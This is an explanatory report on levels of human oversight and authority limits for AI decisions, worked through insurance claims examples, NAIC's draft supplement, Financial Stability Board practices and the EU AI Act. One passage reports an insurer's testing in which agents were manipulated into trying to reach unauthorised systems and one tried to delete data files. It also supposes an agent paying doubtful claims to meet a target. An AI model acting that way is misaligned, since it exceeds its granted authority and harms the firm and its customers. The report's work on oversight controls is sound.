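# Levels of human oversight for AI decisions and how authority limits are enforced

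## What is a level of human oversight, and what is an authority limit?

The level of human oversight for a decision defines what an organisation leaves to artificial intelligence (AI) and what a person must still do. An authority limit is the boundary beyond which a person or an AI system may not decide or act alone. Both ideas are older than modern AI. Engineers have ranked ways of dividing work between people and computers since at least the 1970s, and firms have restricted what their employees may sign for much longer. Insurance is a convenient source of examples because insurers make the same routine decisions thousands of times, and each decision has a monetary value.

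### One claim at three levels

Suppose a burst pipe ruins a ceiling and the homeowner claims $1,800. The file contains a claim form, photographs, a plumber's invoice and the policy, under which the homeowner pays the first $250 of any loss.

The insurer might have a language model condense the file to a single page covering what happened, when, and what the policy says about it. The page proposes nothing. A claims adjuster, the employee who settles claims, reads it and decides what to pay. This is support. Alternatively the model could add a line recommending a payment of $1,550. The adjuster still decides, and may pay some other sum or nothing at all, but now starts from a number. This is augmentation. Or the insurer could connect the model to its payment system, so that $1,550 leaves the account without anyone having looked at the claim, which is automation. (The three words are those of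 US insurance supervisors.)

The model and the file are the same in each case. Only what happens between the model's output and the payment to the homeowner has changed. A level therefore belongs to a decision, not to a model. One model may well work at several levels in an afternoon: automation for $200 of spoiled food, augmentation for the ceiling, and support for a fire that looks like arson.

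Official forms do not always make this easy to record. NAIC's *Artificial Intelligence (AI) Risk Evaluation Supplement* is a draft questionnaire from the National Association of Insurance Commissioners, the body of US state insurance supervisors. Its page on high-risk models has one line for "AI model type (automate, augment, support)", so the label applies to the model as a whole. An insurer with the model just described would have to enter all three, or pick the highest and explain. The insurer also lists the model's use cases on that page, so a careful one could give a type for each use.

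### Systems, agents, decisions and actions

NAIC defines an AI system as a machine-based system that generates outputs, such as predictions, recommendations or content, that influence decisions. The model is the component that has learned from data. An AI agent is an AI system that works through several steps towards a goal and uses tools to act on other systems. An agent with the goal of settling the ceiling claim might ask the plumber for a missing invoice, look up the policy, compare repair prices and instruct the bank, without anyone prompting it at each step. According to minutes from NAIC (2026), Edin Imsirovic of the rating agency AM Best spoke to US supervisors about how expectations of governance may change as AI systems move from predicting, to generating content, to acting.

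A decision is a choice among the organisation's options, such as paying $1,550, paying less or denying the claim. An action is a step that changes something outside the AI system, such as a bank transfer, a letter or an altered record. One decision may need several actions. Some actions happen without anything people would recognise as a decision. For example, when the agent writes to the plumber, it discloses that there is a claim. An insurer can have a person make the decision and software carry out the action. The reverse also happens, as when software decides on a list of payments and a clerk keys them in.

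A routing rule determines whether each proposed decision is executed, sent to a named human role, or refused. For example, the homeowner's insurer might pay amounts up to $2,000 immediately, send anything larger to an adjuster, and refuse any payment to an account that is not the policyholder's. The $2,000 figure is a threshold, a number at which a case changes route. A threshold can also be a probability, such as the estimated chance that the AI's proposal is wrong. An override occurs when an adjuster changes or rejects the AI's proposal.

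### In the loop, on the loop, in command

Support, augmentation and automation describe what the AI contributes. The Spanish government's open-data portal, datos.gob.es (2026), illustrates each term in a competing set based on the person's position in the decision process.

Human-in-the-loop means a person approves each decision before it takes effect. In the portal's example, software extracts data from an application for social benefits, checks it against other records and drafts a resolution, and an employee decides and signs. Human-on-the-loop means the AI acts while a person monitors it and steps in periodically or when needed. For example, a bank's system blocks suspicious transactions, and an analyst can review a block and reverse it. Human-in-command means people set the AI's autonomy and boundaries but do not approve its individual decisions. A public administration might let AI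 rank premises for inspection while officials set its purpose, validate its operating rules, audit the results and keep the power to suspend it. The portal also gives an example with no human in the loop, a building's climate control, and describes that arrangement as reasonable only for narrow tasks with little at stake.

The two vocabularies only partly match. Human-in-the-loop is closest to augmentation, but a person also decides every case under support, where there is no proposal to approve. The term therefore doesn't specify whether the adjuster started with a number from the machine. A human on the loop monitors what the three-level scale would call automation, at least until they intervene, but that scale has no separate level for monitored automation. Human-in-command can apply alongside any of the other arrangements, because somebody sets the boundaries of the insurer's software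 whether adjusters approve every claim or none.

Writers disagree about what the terms for oversight levels mean. *AI and Human Oversight* (Kandikatla and Radeljić, 2025) defines human-in-command as ultimate human authority over the system, but its example is a researcher who approves, modifies or rejects an AI's predictions of safety risks in a clinical trial. Most people would call that human-in-the-loop. In *Beyond Levels of Automation*, a paper on cooperation between people and automated systems, being in the loop means directly controlling the system in real time, which is more than approving what it proposes. An instruction to "keep a human in the loop" therefore leaves much unclear unless it states who must do what before which action.

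### How organisations limit their own people

Insurers already set authority limits for their claims adjusters. A junior adjuster might be allowed to settle claims of up to $10,000, and a senior adjuster up to $50,000. A junior with a $40,000 claim prepares the file, recommends a figure and passes the claim to someone with the authority to settle it. Augmentation software does the same for an adjuster. A board delegates part of its authority to executives, who delegate part of theirs to managers. Nobody can delegate more authority than they have, and whoever delegates it remains answerable for the result.

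Many organisations also require a second signature above a set amount. The second signer may catch a mistake, and a dishonest employee needs an accomplice. Both benefits are lost if the second signer signs everything without checking it.

A different safeguard requires one person to request a payment and another to approve it, largely regardless of the amount. An employee who could both register a supplier and approve its invoices could pay an invented supplier small sums for years without reaching a limit. People can also evade a limit on single payments by splitting them, for example by paying a $15,000 settlement in two payments of $7,500, so organisations also limit the total per claim or per day.

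All of this applies to AI systems too, but they can handle many more claims than an adjuster, who settles perhaps a dozen a day. Suppose the software misreads a common form of invoice and overpays by $300 each time. After 5,000 claims the insurer has lost $1.5 million, even though every payment was under the $2,000 threshold. Capping the loss from a repeated mistake requires a limit on the total as well as on each claim. Separating requester from approver is also much less effective if the approver is a second copy of the same model, which is liable to misread the same invoice in the same way.

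### Scales of automation

Attempts to divide work between people and machines began with lists. A committee of the US National Research Council wrote one in 1951, before the development of a national air traffic control system (Cummings, 2014, *Man versus Machine or Man + Machine?*). The committee credited machines with speed and consistency, and people with judgement and a better grasp of variation. Critics objected that such a list encourages engineers to look for places where a machine can replace a person. Graded scales allowed for arrangements between fully human and fully automated work.

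*Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators* (Sheridan and Verplank, 1978) studies how operators control remote undersea vehicles with different degrees of automation. The ten-level scale in the table is usually named after Sheridan and Verplank, although Cummings describes the ten levels as a later expansion of an earlier framework. The table paraphrases the 2000 version that Cummings prints and roughly matches it to the terms above.

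| Level | What the computer does | Nearest term |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Gives no help | No AI |
| 2 | Lists all the options | Between support and augmentation |
| 3 | Narrows the options to a few | Augmentation |
| 4 | Suggests one option | Augmentation |
| 5 | Carries out its suggestion if a person approves | Augmentation, human-in-the-loop |
| 6 | Carries it out unless a person vetoes it in time | Automation, human-on-the-loop |
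| 7 | Acts, then always informs a person | Automation, human-on-the-loop |
| 8 | Acts, and informs a person who asks | Automation |
| 9 | Acts, and informs a person only if it so decides | Automation |
| 10 | Decides and acts, ignoring people | Automation |

The step from level 5 to level 6 is easy to overlook, and an organisation could describe either level as "human review". If the adjuster does nothing, the claim waits at level 5, but the insurer pays it at level 6. A backlog therefore delays review at level 5 and lets claims be paid without review at level 6.

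Cummings observes that the scale mainly concerns who has authority over the final decision, and much less how a person and a computer might work together. Critics have faulted the scale for this. Cummings replies that nobody intended the levels as rigid design criteria and that they gave engineers terms for comparing designs, which seems a fair defence.

A single number for a whole system is harder to defend, because it can hide differences between the system's functions. Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens (2000) divided the work that automation can take over into four functions: acquiring information, analysing it, selecting a decision or action, and carrying the action out. A designer can set the level of each separately. For the ceiling claim, software might collect the documents unaided, estimate the repair cost for the adjuster to check, let the adjuster decide the amount, and transfer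 the money automatically once the adjuster has signed.

The separation still matters because errors in the automated steps carry over into the human decision that follows. Suppose the plumber noted on the invoice that the pipe had been leaking for months, which rules out payment under this policy, but the summary omits the note. The adjuster decides alone, at the level of oversight that looks safest, and wrongly approves the claim. Manheim and Homewood (2025) make a similar point in *Limits of Safe AI Deployment*, drawing on criticisms of autonomy levels. They argue that such levels assume a single loop of observing, orienting, deciding and acting. The levels highlight problems in deciding and acting, but the failures that critics describe, such as people losing track of the situation, arise largely in orienting, or making sense of what was observed.

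Grading the functions separately also gives a more exact description of a product. On Coverager, an insurance news site, a vendor describes Voltaire, software that writes claims letters. The vendor says the software automates the drafting but not the position on coverage, and that each letter goes through the insurer's own review before a customer sees it. Because this is the vendor's account of its own product, it illustrates the distinction but doesn't show how well the review works.

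One criticism of levels of automation is that they do not identify who is responsible for outcomes. It is among the criticisms that David Kaber of North Carolina State University reviewed, according to EE World Online's summary, *Researchers challenge the levels of automation framework in automated vehicles*. Delegating authority among people identifies a responsible person, because every limit has a holder and someone who granted it.

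### Policy and control

A policy states what should happen, and a control enforces it. "The AI shall not pay more than $2,000 without an adjuster's approval" is a policy when it is written in a manual. It becomes a control when the payment software checks every instruction from the AI and blocks any above $2,000 that lacks an approval. The component that blocks the instruction is called an enforcement point. Relying on a policy alone is often tolerable with human employees, because an adjuster knows the limit and could lose their job for exceeding it. That deterrent doesn't apply to an AI system connected to a payment account, and writing the limit in a manual doesn't change which payments the account will accept.

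Manheim and Homewood make a related distinction between control and oversight. In their usage, control is operational and works before or during an event to prevent failure. Oversight is either policy and governance or a review after the event, and it serves to detect failures, remedy them or create incentives against future ones. They add that oversight can prevent harm only through some control. For example, an alert about a suspicious payment can prevent a loss only if someone who receives it can stop the transfer.

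In narrow applications, Manheim and Homewood note, designers can define strict limits and have a program enforce them, as they do for fuel injector pumps, which work too fast for any human to supervise. This is enough without human oversight only if the designers have formalised every situation in which the limits need to apply. An insurer can easily formalise a $2,000 cap, but it still needs an adjuster to judge whether a settlement is fair. Adding a person does not automatically add a control, however. Manheim and Homewood see only a "veneer of human oversight" where the person's job is to approve a result that the computer has already fixed. An adjuster's approval is a control if the adjuster is free to refuse and a refusal stops the payment.

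## How do US insurance supervisors define support, augmentation and automation?

States are the main regulators of insurers in the US. Each state has a department that licenses and examines insurers and enforces the state's insurance law. The heads of these departments work together through the National Association of Insurance Commissioners (NAIC), which drafts model laws, handbooks for examiners and other guidance but cannot make a state adopt them.

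NAIC issued principles for AI in 2020 and a Model Bulletin on the Use of Artificial Intelligence Systems by Insurers in 2023. The bulletin concerns the controls and processes an insurer adopts to use AI systems responsibly, which NAIC calls an AIS Program. In May 2025 NAIC asked whether the states also needed a uniform law, according to McDermott Will & Schulte's *Update on NAIC's Consideration of AI Model Law for Insurers* (2025). An NAIC working group also drafted a questionnaire, the AI Systems Evaluation Tool, to help supervisors find out which AI systems an insurer runs and how it controls them. In 2026 the group renamed it the AI Risk Evaluation Supplement to reduce confusion about its purpose, according to PYMNTS's *Insurance Regulators Get Schooled on AI Governance*. The supplement is a common set of questions for examinations and other inquiries, not a certification, a rating system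 or a new law.

### The three definitions

NAIC scheduled version 5.0 of the supplement for public comment in September 2026. That draft classifies a system as support if it "provides information but does not suggest a decision or action to a human", as augmentation if it "suggests an answer and/or advises a human who is making a decision", and as automation if it "does not involve human intervention".

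The draft uses the word "suggest" to separate support from augmentation and "intervention" to separate augmentation from automation, but it defines neither word. Hardly any system runs without human intervention in the literal sense, since people choose its settings and can usually correct its mistakes. The definition of automation makes more sense if "intervention" means human action after the system produces an output and before that output affects the customer. On that reading, an insurer has still automated a payment even if it reverses a mistake a week later.

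The definition of augmentation requires a human to be making a decision, but it sets no minimum for how much thought they give it. It covers both an adjuster who investigates every suggestion and one who accepts three hundred an hour.

The scale seems to be older than the questionnaire. By late 2023, NAIC had completed surveys of AI use by auto, home and life insurers, according to Mondaq's *US NAIC Fall 2023 National Meeting Highlights*. A survey of health insurers followed. Regulators planned to send the life survey in a formal examination call letter at the end of April 2023, with answers due a month later, according to Mondaq's *US NAIC Spring 2023 National Meeting Highlights* (2023). A margin note in the draft for the pilot, NAIC's *AI Systems Evaluation Tool Pilot* (2026), links the surveys to the supplement. Beside Exhibit A, Miguel Romero of NAIC wrote that staff would add definitions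 for "two terms from the surveys". Romero didn't name the terms, but they were probably "augment" and "automate", the two verbs in a rule just added to that exhibit.

### The four exhibits and the rule on consumer impact

The supplement has four parts, which NAIC calls exhibits. The three levels have a field of their own in only one of them.

| Exhibit | What the insurer reports | Where the levels come in |
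|---|---|---|
| A | Numbers of AI systems and models in each area of business | Models that augment and models that automate go into one count |
| B | Governance, testing and oversight of vendors | No field, but a question about whether a human is in the loop |
| C | Details of each high-risk model | One field: automate, augment or support |
| D | Types and sources of data | Nowhere |

Supervisors can start with Exhibit A and stop there if the insurer's use of AI turns out to be small or low in risk. For each area, such as underwriting or claims, the insurer reports how many AI systems it uses and how many it introduced recently. It then counts the models with a direct consumer impact and those with a material financial impact. It splits both counts into generalised linear models (GLMs, a conventional statistical method for pricing), generative or agentic AI, and everything else.

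Under the instructions to Exhibit A, a model has direct consumer impact if it augments or automates decisions related to consumers, but not if it only supports them. Version 5.0 adds a longer definition with a second condition, that the output could create a final outcome for a consumer, such as a premium, a denial or a settlement. According to NAIC, the term applies less to internal analytics and back-office tools that don't materially affect the outcome for a specific consumer. The two definitions usually agree, but they could lead to different classifications of software that suggests which adjuster should take a claim, because that decision relates to a consumer but doesn't create a final outcome.

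Counting augmentation together with automation makes sense because an adjuster who starts from a model's figure may simply accept it. It also prevents an insurer from removing a model from the count just by adding an approval button. However, the count doesn't show how much happens without a person. An insurer that uses ten models for claims reports ten whether one or nine of them trigger payments without an adjuster, with the rest used only for advice.

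Exhibit C would distinguish them, but only for models that the insurer rates as high-risk. For other models, the difference might appear in Exhibit B, where insurers can answer in prose. For systems that directly affect consumers, its questions cover whether a human is in the loop, whether volumes are high, how the insurer finds and resolves errors, and whether it cut staff when it introduced the system. A supervisor who wants to know how many claims an insurer pays without human approval would still have to ask for the number.

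### Cases on the border

The summary that left out the plumber's note counts as support because it proposed nothing, even though the omission led the adjuster to approve the ceiling claim wrongly. Under the rule in Exhibit A, the model that wrote it counts as having no direct consumer impact, however many such claims it affects. The model could still appear in the financial count, which doesn't depend on the level. Much of the AI use that Edin Imsirovic of AM Best described to supervisors in August 2026 would also be support. Imsirovic said insurers use AI in underwriting mainly to turn unstructured documents into data, and in claims to help adjusters with summaries.

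Small changes in wording can also turn a summary from support into augmentation. Suppose the model includes the plumber's note and puts the policy's exclusion for gradual leaks next to it, under the heading "Possible grounds for denial". No sentence recommends denying the claim, but most adjusters would take the summary as a suggestion to deny it. A workable test is whether a reader could tell which decision the summary suggests, in which case augmentation is the more accurate label.

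A ranked queue is harder to classify, because its effect depends on how far down the list people work. Suppose software scores 400 claims a week for signs of fraud, and investigators have time for the top 60. For those 60, the ranking is augmentation, because it amounts to advice to investigate and a person decides what to do. The other 340 go forward without anyone considering an investigation, so the software has in effect decided against one, which is automation. A customer near the top may wait weeks for money, even though an insurer could describe the list as an internal tool for allocating work. The supplement's examples of claims operations include both triage and fraud detection, which suggests that supervisors expect to hear about such tools.

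Suppose an insurer lets software pay claims alone but sends every denial to an adjuster. The payments are automation. The denials are augmentation if the software proposes them. If the software only passes on claims it can't approve, without proposing a decision, the denials look like support, although an adjuster who knows why claims arrive may treat their arrival as a hint. Partial payments can bypass the adjuster. If the software pays $900 on the ceiling claim when the policy covers $1,550, it has denied $650 without an adjuster's involvement. The insurer therefore has to treat any payment below the amount due as a denial, or an adjuster won't review these underpaid claims.

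The definitions also fit poorly where people can object to a decision before it takes effect. An insurer might hold each payment for 24 hours so that an adjuster can cancel it, which is level 6 on the ten-level scale. The label would then depend on whether an adjuster intervened, so it would change from claim to claim even though the software stayed the same. It is better to classify the arrangement by what happens if nobody acts, which makes this one automation because the payment goes out.

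Exhibit C has a single field for the level, so an insurer whose system works at all three levels needs to give one for each use case. NAIC acknowledges a related difficulty in its instructions, that some answers may suit the AI system better than the AI model, and advises insurers to discuss it with the regulator. Systems with mixed levels are more common with agents, because NAIC's definition of agentic AI doesn't specify who makes the final decision. An agent might write to a plumber and retrieve the policy unaided, then recommend a payment to an adjuster. The letter is automated and the payment is augmented, so each needs its own entry.

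### The effect of the classification

The label does not limit what a model may decide. An insurer would enter "automate" for its claims model whether the model could pay $200 or $200,000. The closest thing to an authority limit in Exhibit C is a field for the model's limitations, where the insurer can describe restrictions on its use and other guardrails. An insurer could report a $2,000 cap there, but it would have chosen that cap itself.

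The insurer also uses its own criteria to decide which models are high-risk for Exhibit C, although supervisors may ask how it arrived at them. Either the supervisor or the insurer may set the threshold for what is financially material. NAIC says that its questions about an AIS Program do not create new requirements for one.

Supervisors want ratings of inherent risk, the risk before any controls, but it is unclear whether human review counts as a control. If an adjuster's approval is a control, a model that recommends payments should get the same inherent risk rating as one that makes them. An insurer that treats the adjuster as part of the system would probably give it a lower rating. Treating approval as a control seems preferable because it stops an insurer from lowering a rating simply by naming an approver.

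At the working group's meeting on 19 November 2025, Eric Ellsworth of Checkbook Health asked how the group might address who is in charge when an AI issues a determination, and how much authority information in an AI system has compared with a human process. Michael Humphreys, the Pennsylvania commissioner who chaired the group, replied that it would be best to return to this later and that line-by-line comments would help most, according to the minutes in NAIC's *2025 Fall National Meeting* (2025). The later drafts still have no field for the person who holds the authority.

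Supervisors nevertheless use the answers to identify an insurer's risks and to plan what an examination will cover. Mondaq's *What to Do if You Receive a NAIC AI Systems Evaluation Tool* describes a pilot request as a de facto early inquiry that may influence the scope of an examination. Insurers therefore have a reason to answer "support" wherever the definitions leave them a choice.

### The pilot, the objections and the revisions

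The working group distributed version 2.0 on 5 November 2025 and edited the text on screen during a half-day session in December (NAIC, 2025). Hilton, in *NAIC's 2026 AI evaluation pilot moves ahead as industry balks*, reported heavy criticism from trade groups, but the regulators kept to their plan for a trial in 2026. The February draft named ten participating states: Colorado, Connecticut, Florida, Iowa, Maryland, Pennsylvania, Rhode Island, Vermont, Virginia and Wisconsin. California and Louisiana joined later, bringing the total to twelve.

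The pilot began in March 2026 and was scheduled to end in September. States mostly approached insurers based in their own territory, according to Bressler's *Technological Advancements Are Top of Mind at the NAIC* (2026). Some asked the questions during examinations they had already planned, and others sent a separate questionnaire. Each state could change or add questions, so the answers may not be fully comparable. The states' regulators met almost weekly to compare experiences, and NAIC surveyed the participating companies.

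Much of the industry's case came from the American Council of Life Insurers (ACLI), whose members hold 93 percent of US life insurance industry assets. In *AI Systems Evaluation Tool 2.0* (2025), a letter proposing edits, ACLI asked for voluntary participation, no punitive measures during the pilot, stronger confidentiality and fewer duplicate requests. It also wanted to remove Exhibit D, which it considered too burdensome. David Snyder of the American Property Casualty Insurance Association had already asked whether the pilot would be mandatory. Humphreys answered that NAIC could not bind the states, and that Pennsylvania would work with companies case by case. Whether an insurer had to take part therefore depended on its own supervisor.

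ACLI proposed an edit that would have excluded from Exhibit A any algorithmic system that does not make autonomous decisions, arguing that such systems are not AI applications. Read literally, this would have removed many systems that only advise. The regulators accepted another ACLI request, to count only "direct" consumer impact, where version 2.0 had just "consumer impact". But the February draft then classed models that augment decisions as having direct impact, along with those that automate them. A model can therefore still be counted when a human makes the decision.

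ACLI raised the scope again in a letter of July 2026, which NAIC published with version 5.0. It argued that the definition of an AI system could cover fixed pricing formulas, and asked NAIC to exclude GLMs and similar transparent models. It cited the European insurance supervisor's view that the risks of such models come mainly from governance and business practices, not from their structure. NAIC kept GLMs in the supplement, saying that they too can cause unfair discrimination, but gave them separate columns so that supervisors can narrow their inquiries. Law360's *NAIC Expands Insurer AI Evaluation Pilot To Machine Learning*, from September 2026, described the pilot's scope as broadening, although ACLI had asked NAIC to narrow it.

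ACLI had more success on other points. Version 5.0 omits the rows for legal and compliance work and for services to insurance agents, which ACLI had criticised. NAIC also defined "AI model", as ACLI had asked. Supervisors may accept answers that an insurer has already given to another state, and they should cite the confidentiality law that protects the information. However, Exhibit D remains. ACLI had also proposed limiting consumer impact to decisions that affect a consumer adversely, but the new definition of direct impact doesn't include this limit, so a model that only approves claims still counts.

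NAIC's summary of the main changes in version 5.0 lists none to the definitions of support, augmentation or automation. The timetable set a 14-day comment period for version 6.0 in October and a vote on version 7.0 at the Fall National Meeting in Dallas on 14–17 November 2026. The working group's page, NAIC's *2026 Charges*, lists public discussions on 8 October and 2 November and a session in Dallas on 16 November, but it records no adoption, so the wording of version 5.0 is best treated as a draft. Even an adopted supplement would be optional for the states, and they can also act on their own. Connecticut, a pilot state, has proposed ongoing testing of AI in underwriting and claims (Rodriguez, 2026, *Connecticut proposes ongoing testing of AI in underwriting and claims*).

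## What do other regulators and laws require of the human?

NAIC's three levels describe how an insurer uses a model, but don't require it to keep a person involved. Other rules do, in different ways. Guidance for financial firms mostly lets each firm choose oversight that suits the risk. The European Union's AI Act requires developers to build certain systems so that a person can oversee them, and requires the organisations using those systems to appoint someone capable of doing so. Data protection law and some health insurance law reserve certain decisions for a human. An insurer could comply with one of these rules and break another. For example, giving a well-trained employee a clear screen and a stop button wouldn't satisfy a law that allows only a clinician to refuse treatment.

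### Choosing a form of oversight

The Financial Stability Board coordinates the work of national financial authorities and international standard-setters, but its decisions are not binding. Its *Sound Practices for Responsible Adoption of Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2026), a consultation report of 10 June, proposed 12 practices for banks, insurers and other financial institutions. Under Sound Practice 10, firms should match human oversight to the materiality, risk, autonomy, complexity and explainability of each use of AI. The draft lists six common forms of oversight.

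| Form | What people do | The Board's example |
|---|---|---|
| Human-in-the-loop | Approve every decision the AI makes | Approving a health insurance claim |
| AI-in-the-loop | Stay in control while AI helps them monitor performance | Responding to alerts that AI generates |
| Human-on-the-loop | Intervene periodically or only where necessary | Taking over from a chatbot when it detects a frustrated customer |
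| Human-in-command | Decide how much autonomy the AI has, set guardrails and manage its overall impact | Overseeing highly autonomous AI, such as agents |
| Kill switch | Halt the AI or constrain what it does | Disabling algorithmic trading |
| Contestability | Hear appeals against the AI's outputs and provide redress | Letting customers appeal loan denials they think are biased |

A firm can combine most of these forms, which are not steps on a scale. The insurer in the ceiling example might let software pay small claims while an adjuster monitors the payments, let a manager switch the software off, and let customers appeal. The Board suggests human-in-the-loop where accuracy matters more than speed, which explains why its example is a health insurance claim. It expects AI-in-the-loop to become more useful as firms run more AI systems.

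Each form also has a weakness. A human on the loop relies on alerts. In the Board's examples, the alert comes from a low confidence score, a frustrated customer or more requests than the chatbot can handle, so a wrong answer would go unnoticed if the confidence score was high, the customer was calm and the number of requests was manageable. A kill switch is useful only once somebody knows something has gone wrong, and the firm needs a way to carry on without the AI. The Board allows for this by including gradual switches, which hand work back to people in stages, but an insurer that hands back 5,000 claims a week still needs enough adjusters to settle them.

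A right of appeal works only for errors that customers notice and dislike. If software overpays every claimant by $300, hardly anyone will appeal. Appeals also come after the decision, when the customer may already have paid for the repair with borrowed money. A right of appeal is therefore a weak substitute for checking decisions before they take effect, although it can reveal errors that the firm's staff overlooked.

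Whichever form of oversight a firm chooses, the Board considers it meaningful only if people have "sufficient ability, authority, and incentive to intervene". It contrasts this with nominal or box-ticking oversight. An adjuster who sees the recommended payment but not the plumber's invoice lacks the ability to intervene. One who needs a manager's permission to change the figure lacks the authority. An adjuster with both still has an incentive not to intervene if their bonus depends on the number of claims closed.

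The draft gives firms some ways to meet this test. They can design systems that show a confidence score or request human feedback in particular situations. They can reward staff for the quality of their oversight decisions, record when people override the AI, and use the patterns to improve the system and the review. The Board also recommends that people other than the designers monitor a system after launch, since they are likely to be more objective. Firms should document who is responsible at each stage and train those people for that stage.

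Oversight is harder when a firm buys a system from a vendor, because the vendor has already decided what a reviewer can see and change. The Board therefore says that a firm should check before buying whether the product's design allows meaningful oversight, and how much of the oversight the vendor will do itself, for example when it releases a new version of a generative model. An insurer that learns only after signing the contract that its adjusters cannot edit a recommendation has few good options.

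In its draft, the Financial Stability Board suggests that firms using generative AI or agents define triggers for switching between forms of oversight, based on performance metrics or user requests. If a test gives poor results, firms can temporarily increase human oversight or limit the system to lower-risk work. For example, an insurer that finds more errors than usual in a sample of automatic payments might require an adjuster to approve every payment until it has fixed the cause. For agents, the Board also suggests limits on the actions they may take, including controls on agents that move money.

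### The final report and other financial guidance

The Board published its final report on 15 October 2026. It still contains 12 voluntary practices, with human oversight as the tenth, according to DIGIT's *12 Steps to Safer AI Adoption in Financial Services* (2026). The revisions added material on agents, documentation, transparency and third-party risk.

The main change for human oversight concerns agents. The draft suggested human approval at "appropriate checkpoints". The final guidance recommends that firms set clear, risk-based triggers for when an agent must seek human approval, and calls for more intensive oversight where the risk is higher, according to The Express Tribune's *Global financial watchdog calls for more human oversight of agentic AI* (2026). A trigger is closer to a routing rule than a checkpoint is, because it specifies when the agent must stop and wait. The $2,000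 threshold in the ceiling example is a trigger based on the amount alone. A risk-based trigger might also stop a $300 payment to a bank account the customer added yesterday.

The Board also dropped the draft's recommendation that firms adapt their human resources controls to agents, treating them as "synthetic employees". The final report instead warns that agents do not reason like humans and may interpret their goals in unexpected ways. This change seems sensible. An employee's authority limit works partly because the employee understands its purpose. A junior adjuster with a target of closing claims within five days would not usually pay a doubtful claim just to meet it, but an agent with the same target might. A case study in the final report also supports the change. A large life insurer found during testing that people could manipulate agents into trying to access unauthorised systems,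 and one agent tried to delete data files. Comparing agents with employees is still useful for deciding who grants an agent its authority and who answers for the result, but not for predicting how the agent will behave.

Executives of the Bank of England and the Financial Stability Board suggested in May 2026 that retaining overall accountability matters more than approving individual decisions, according to *Regulators question human-in-the-loop as AI governance tool* (Alexander, 2026). The two safeguards are separate, since a bank can make an executive answerable for a system whose decisions nobody approves, or employ dozens of approvers without making anyone answerable for the system as a whole. Accountability gives someone a reason to fix a system that makes repeated mistakes, but it won't stop a particular wrong payment.

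Singapore's guidelines also put accountability first. The Monetary Authority of Singapore, the country's central bank and financial supervisor, issued them on 7 October 2026 for all financial institutions and all AI technologies. They take effect a year later, and institutions may phase them in, according to Xinhua's *Singapore issues AI risk-management guidelines for financial institutions* (2026). The main expectations include clear accountability for AI risks and controls in proportion to those risks. CNA's *Financial institutions remain accountable for third-party AI under new MAS guidelines* (2026) reports that institutions also remain accountable for AI that a third party develops or operates for them. An insurer in Singapore therefore can't blame its vendor for a wrongly denied claim. Because the guidelines set out what the supervisor expects, they have more practical weight than the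 Board's menu of practices.

The International Organization of Securities Commissions (IOSCO), which brings together the world's securities regulators, published an AI Supervisory Toolkit in May 2026. The toolkit is for supervisors, whereas the Board's practices are for firms. The two overlap enough that the Global Financial Markets Association, a trade body, mentioned the toolkit in its comments on the Board's draft (GFMA (2026)).

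### Making oversight possible: the EU AI Act

The EU's AI Act of 2024 is binding law, and its rules on human oversight apply to AI systems it classes as high-risk. Some of these are regulated products, such as machinery or medical devices, or safety components of such products. Others are listed in Annex III, which includes systems for assessing individuals' creditworthiness and for risk assessment and pricing in life and health insurance. Home insurance isn't on the list, so these rules don't cover the software that handles the ceiling claim, regardless of the amount it pays or denies.

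A listed system is also exempt from the high-risk class if it does not materially influence the outcome of a decision, for example because it performs only a preparatory task. The exemption resembles NAIC's decision not to count models that only support decisions, but it never applies to a system that profiles people, meaning one that evaluates personal characteristics such as health or finances.

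The Act divides responsibility between a system's provider and its deployer. The provider develops the system, or has it developed, and puts its own name on it. The deployer uses it. If a life insurer buys software that recommends a premium for each applicant, the vendor is the provider and the insurer is the deployer. An insurer that builds the software itself is both.

Article 14 mainly governs how the provider designs a high-risk system. Its first paragraph requires a design that lets people oversee the system effectively while it is in use, including through a suitable interface. Under the second paragraph, oversight aims to prevent or minimise risks to health, safety and fundamental rights, both in normal use and under reasonably foreseeable misuse. The third paragraph requires oversight measures that match the system's risk, autonomy and context. The provider can build these into the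 system, specify measures for the deployer to carry out, or do both. For example, the vendor of the premium software might build in a button for rejecting a recommendation, and instruct the insurer to have an underwriter examine every applicant with a rare illness.

The fourth paragraph lists what the system must enable the overseers to do, as far as is appropriate and proportionate:

- Understand the system's capacities and limitations well enough to monitor it and detect anomalies. An underwriter would need to know, for instance, that the vendor trained the model on few applicants over 80.
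- Remain aware of automation bias, especially when the system gives information or recommendations to people who make decisions.
- Interpret the output correctly. A risk score of 0.7 might be a probability of death within a period or merely a position in a ranking, and the underwriter needs to know which.
- Decide not to use the system in a particular case, or disregard, override or reverse its output.
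- Interrupt the system with a stop button or similar procedure that brings it to a safe halt.

The Act requires that the overseer be able to do these things, but not that they do them on every decision. An insurer could let the software set premiums automatically while an underwriter monitors the results, provided the underwriter can step in. Article 14 therefore allows human-on-the-loop as well as human-in-the-loop oversight, even if the underwriter never overrides anything.

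The fifth paragraph sets a stricter rule for remote biometric identification, such as recognising a face in a crowd. The deployer may not act on an identification until at least two competent, trained and authorised people have separately verified and confirmed it. EU or national law can waive the two-person requirement as disproportionate in law enforcement, migration, border control and asylum. The rule resembles the second signature required for company payments, but it specifies that the two people must check separately.

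Article 26 requires deployers to use high-risk AI systems according to the provider's instructions and to assign oversight to people with the necessary "competence, training and authority, as well as the necessary support" (Springlex, *Article 26 Obligations of deployers of high-risk AI systems*). Deployers may organise their own resources for this, so the Act doesn't specify how many underwriters an insurer must employ or how long each should spend on a file. To the extent that deployers control the input data, they must also ensure that it is relevant and sufficiently representative. This matters because a reviewer may be unable to tell that an applicant's medical history was incomplete before the model scored it.

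Once the system is running, deployers must also monitor it, keep any automatically generated logs they control for at least six months, and tell people when a listed system makes or helps make decisions about them. Deployers with reason to think the system presents a risk must suspend its use and inform the provider and the authorities.

Article 26's competence and training correspond to the Board's "ability", and both texts mention authority. The Board's third condition, an incentive to intervene, has no clear equivalent in Article 26. "Support" might cover enough time for the job, but it is hard to read it as a limit on bonuses for speed. An insurer could therefore appoint a qualified underwriter with full authority to reject recommendations, pay them by the file, and arguably still comply.

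### When the AI Act's duties apply

Neither article applies yet. Both were due to apply from 2 August 2026, but *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, amended the Act before then. The amending regulation appeared in the EU's Official Journal on 24 July and entered into force three days later, according to Lewis Silkin's *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026).

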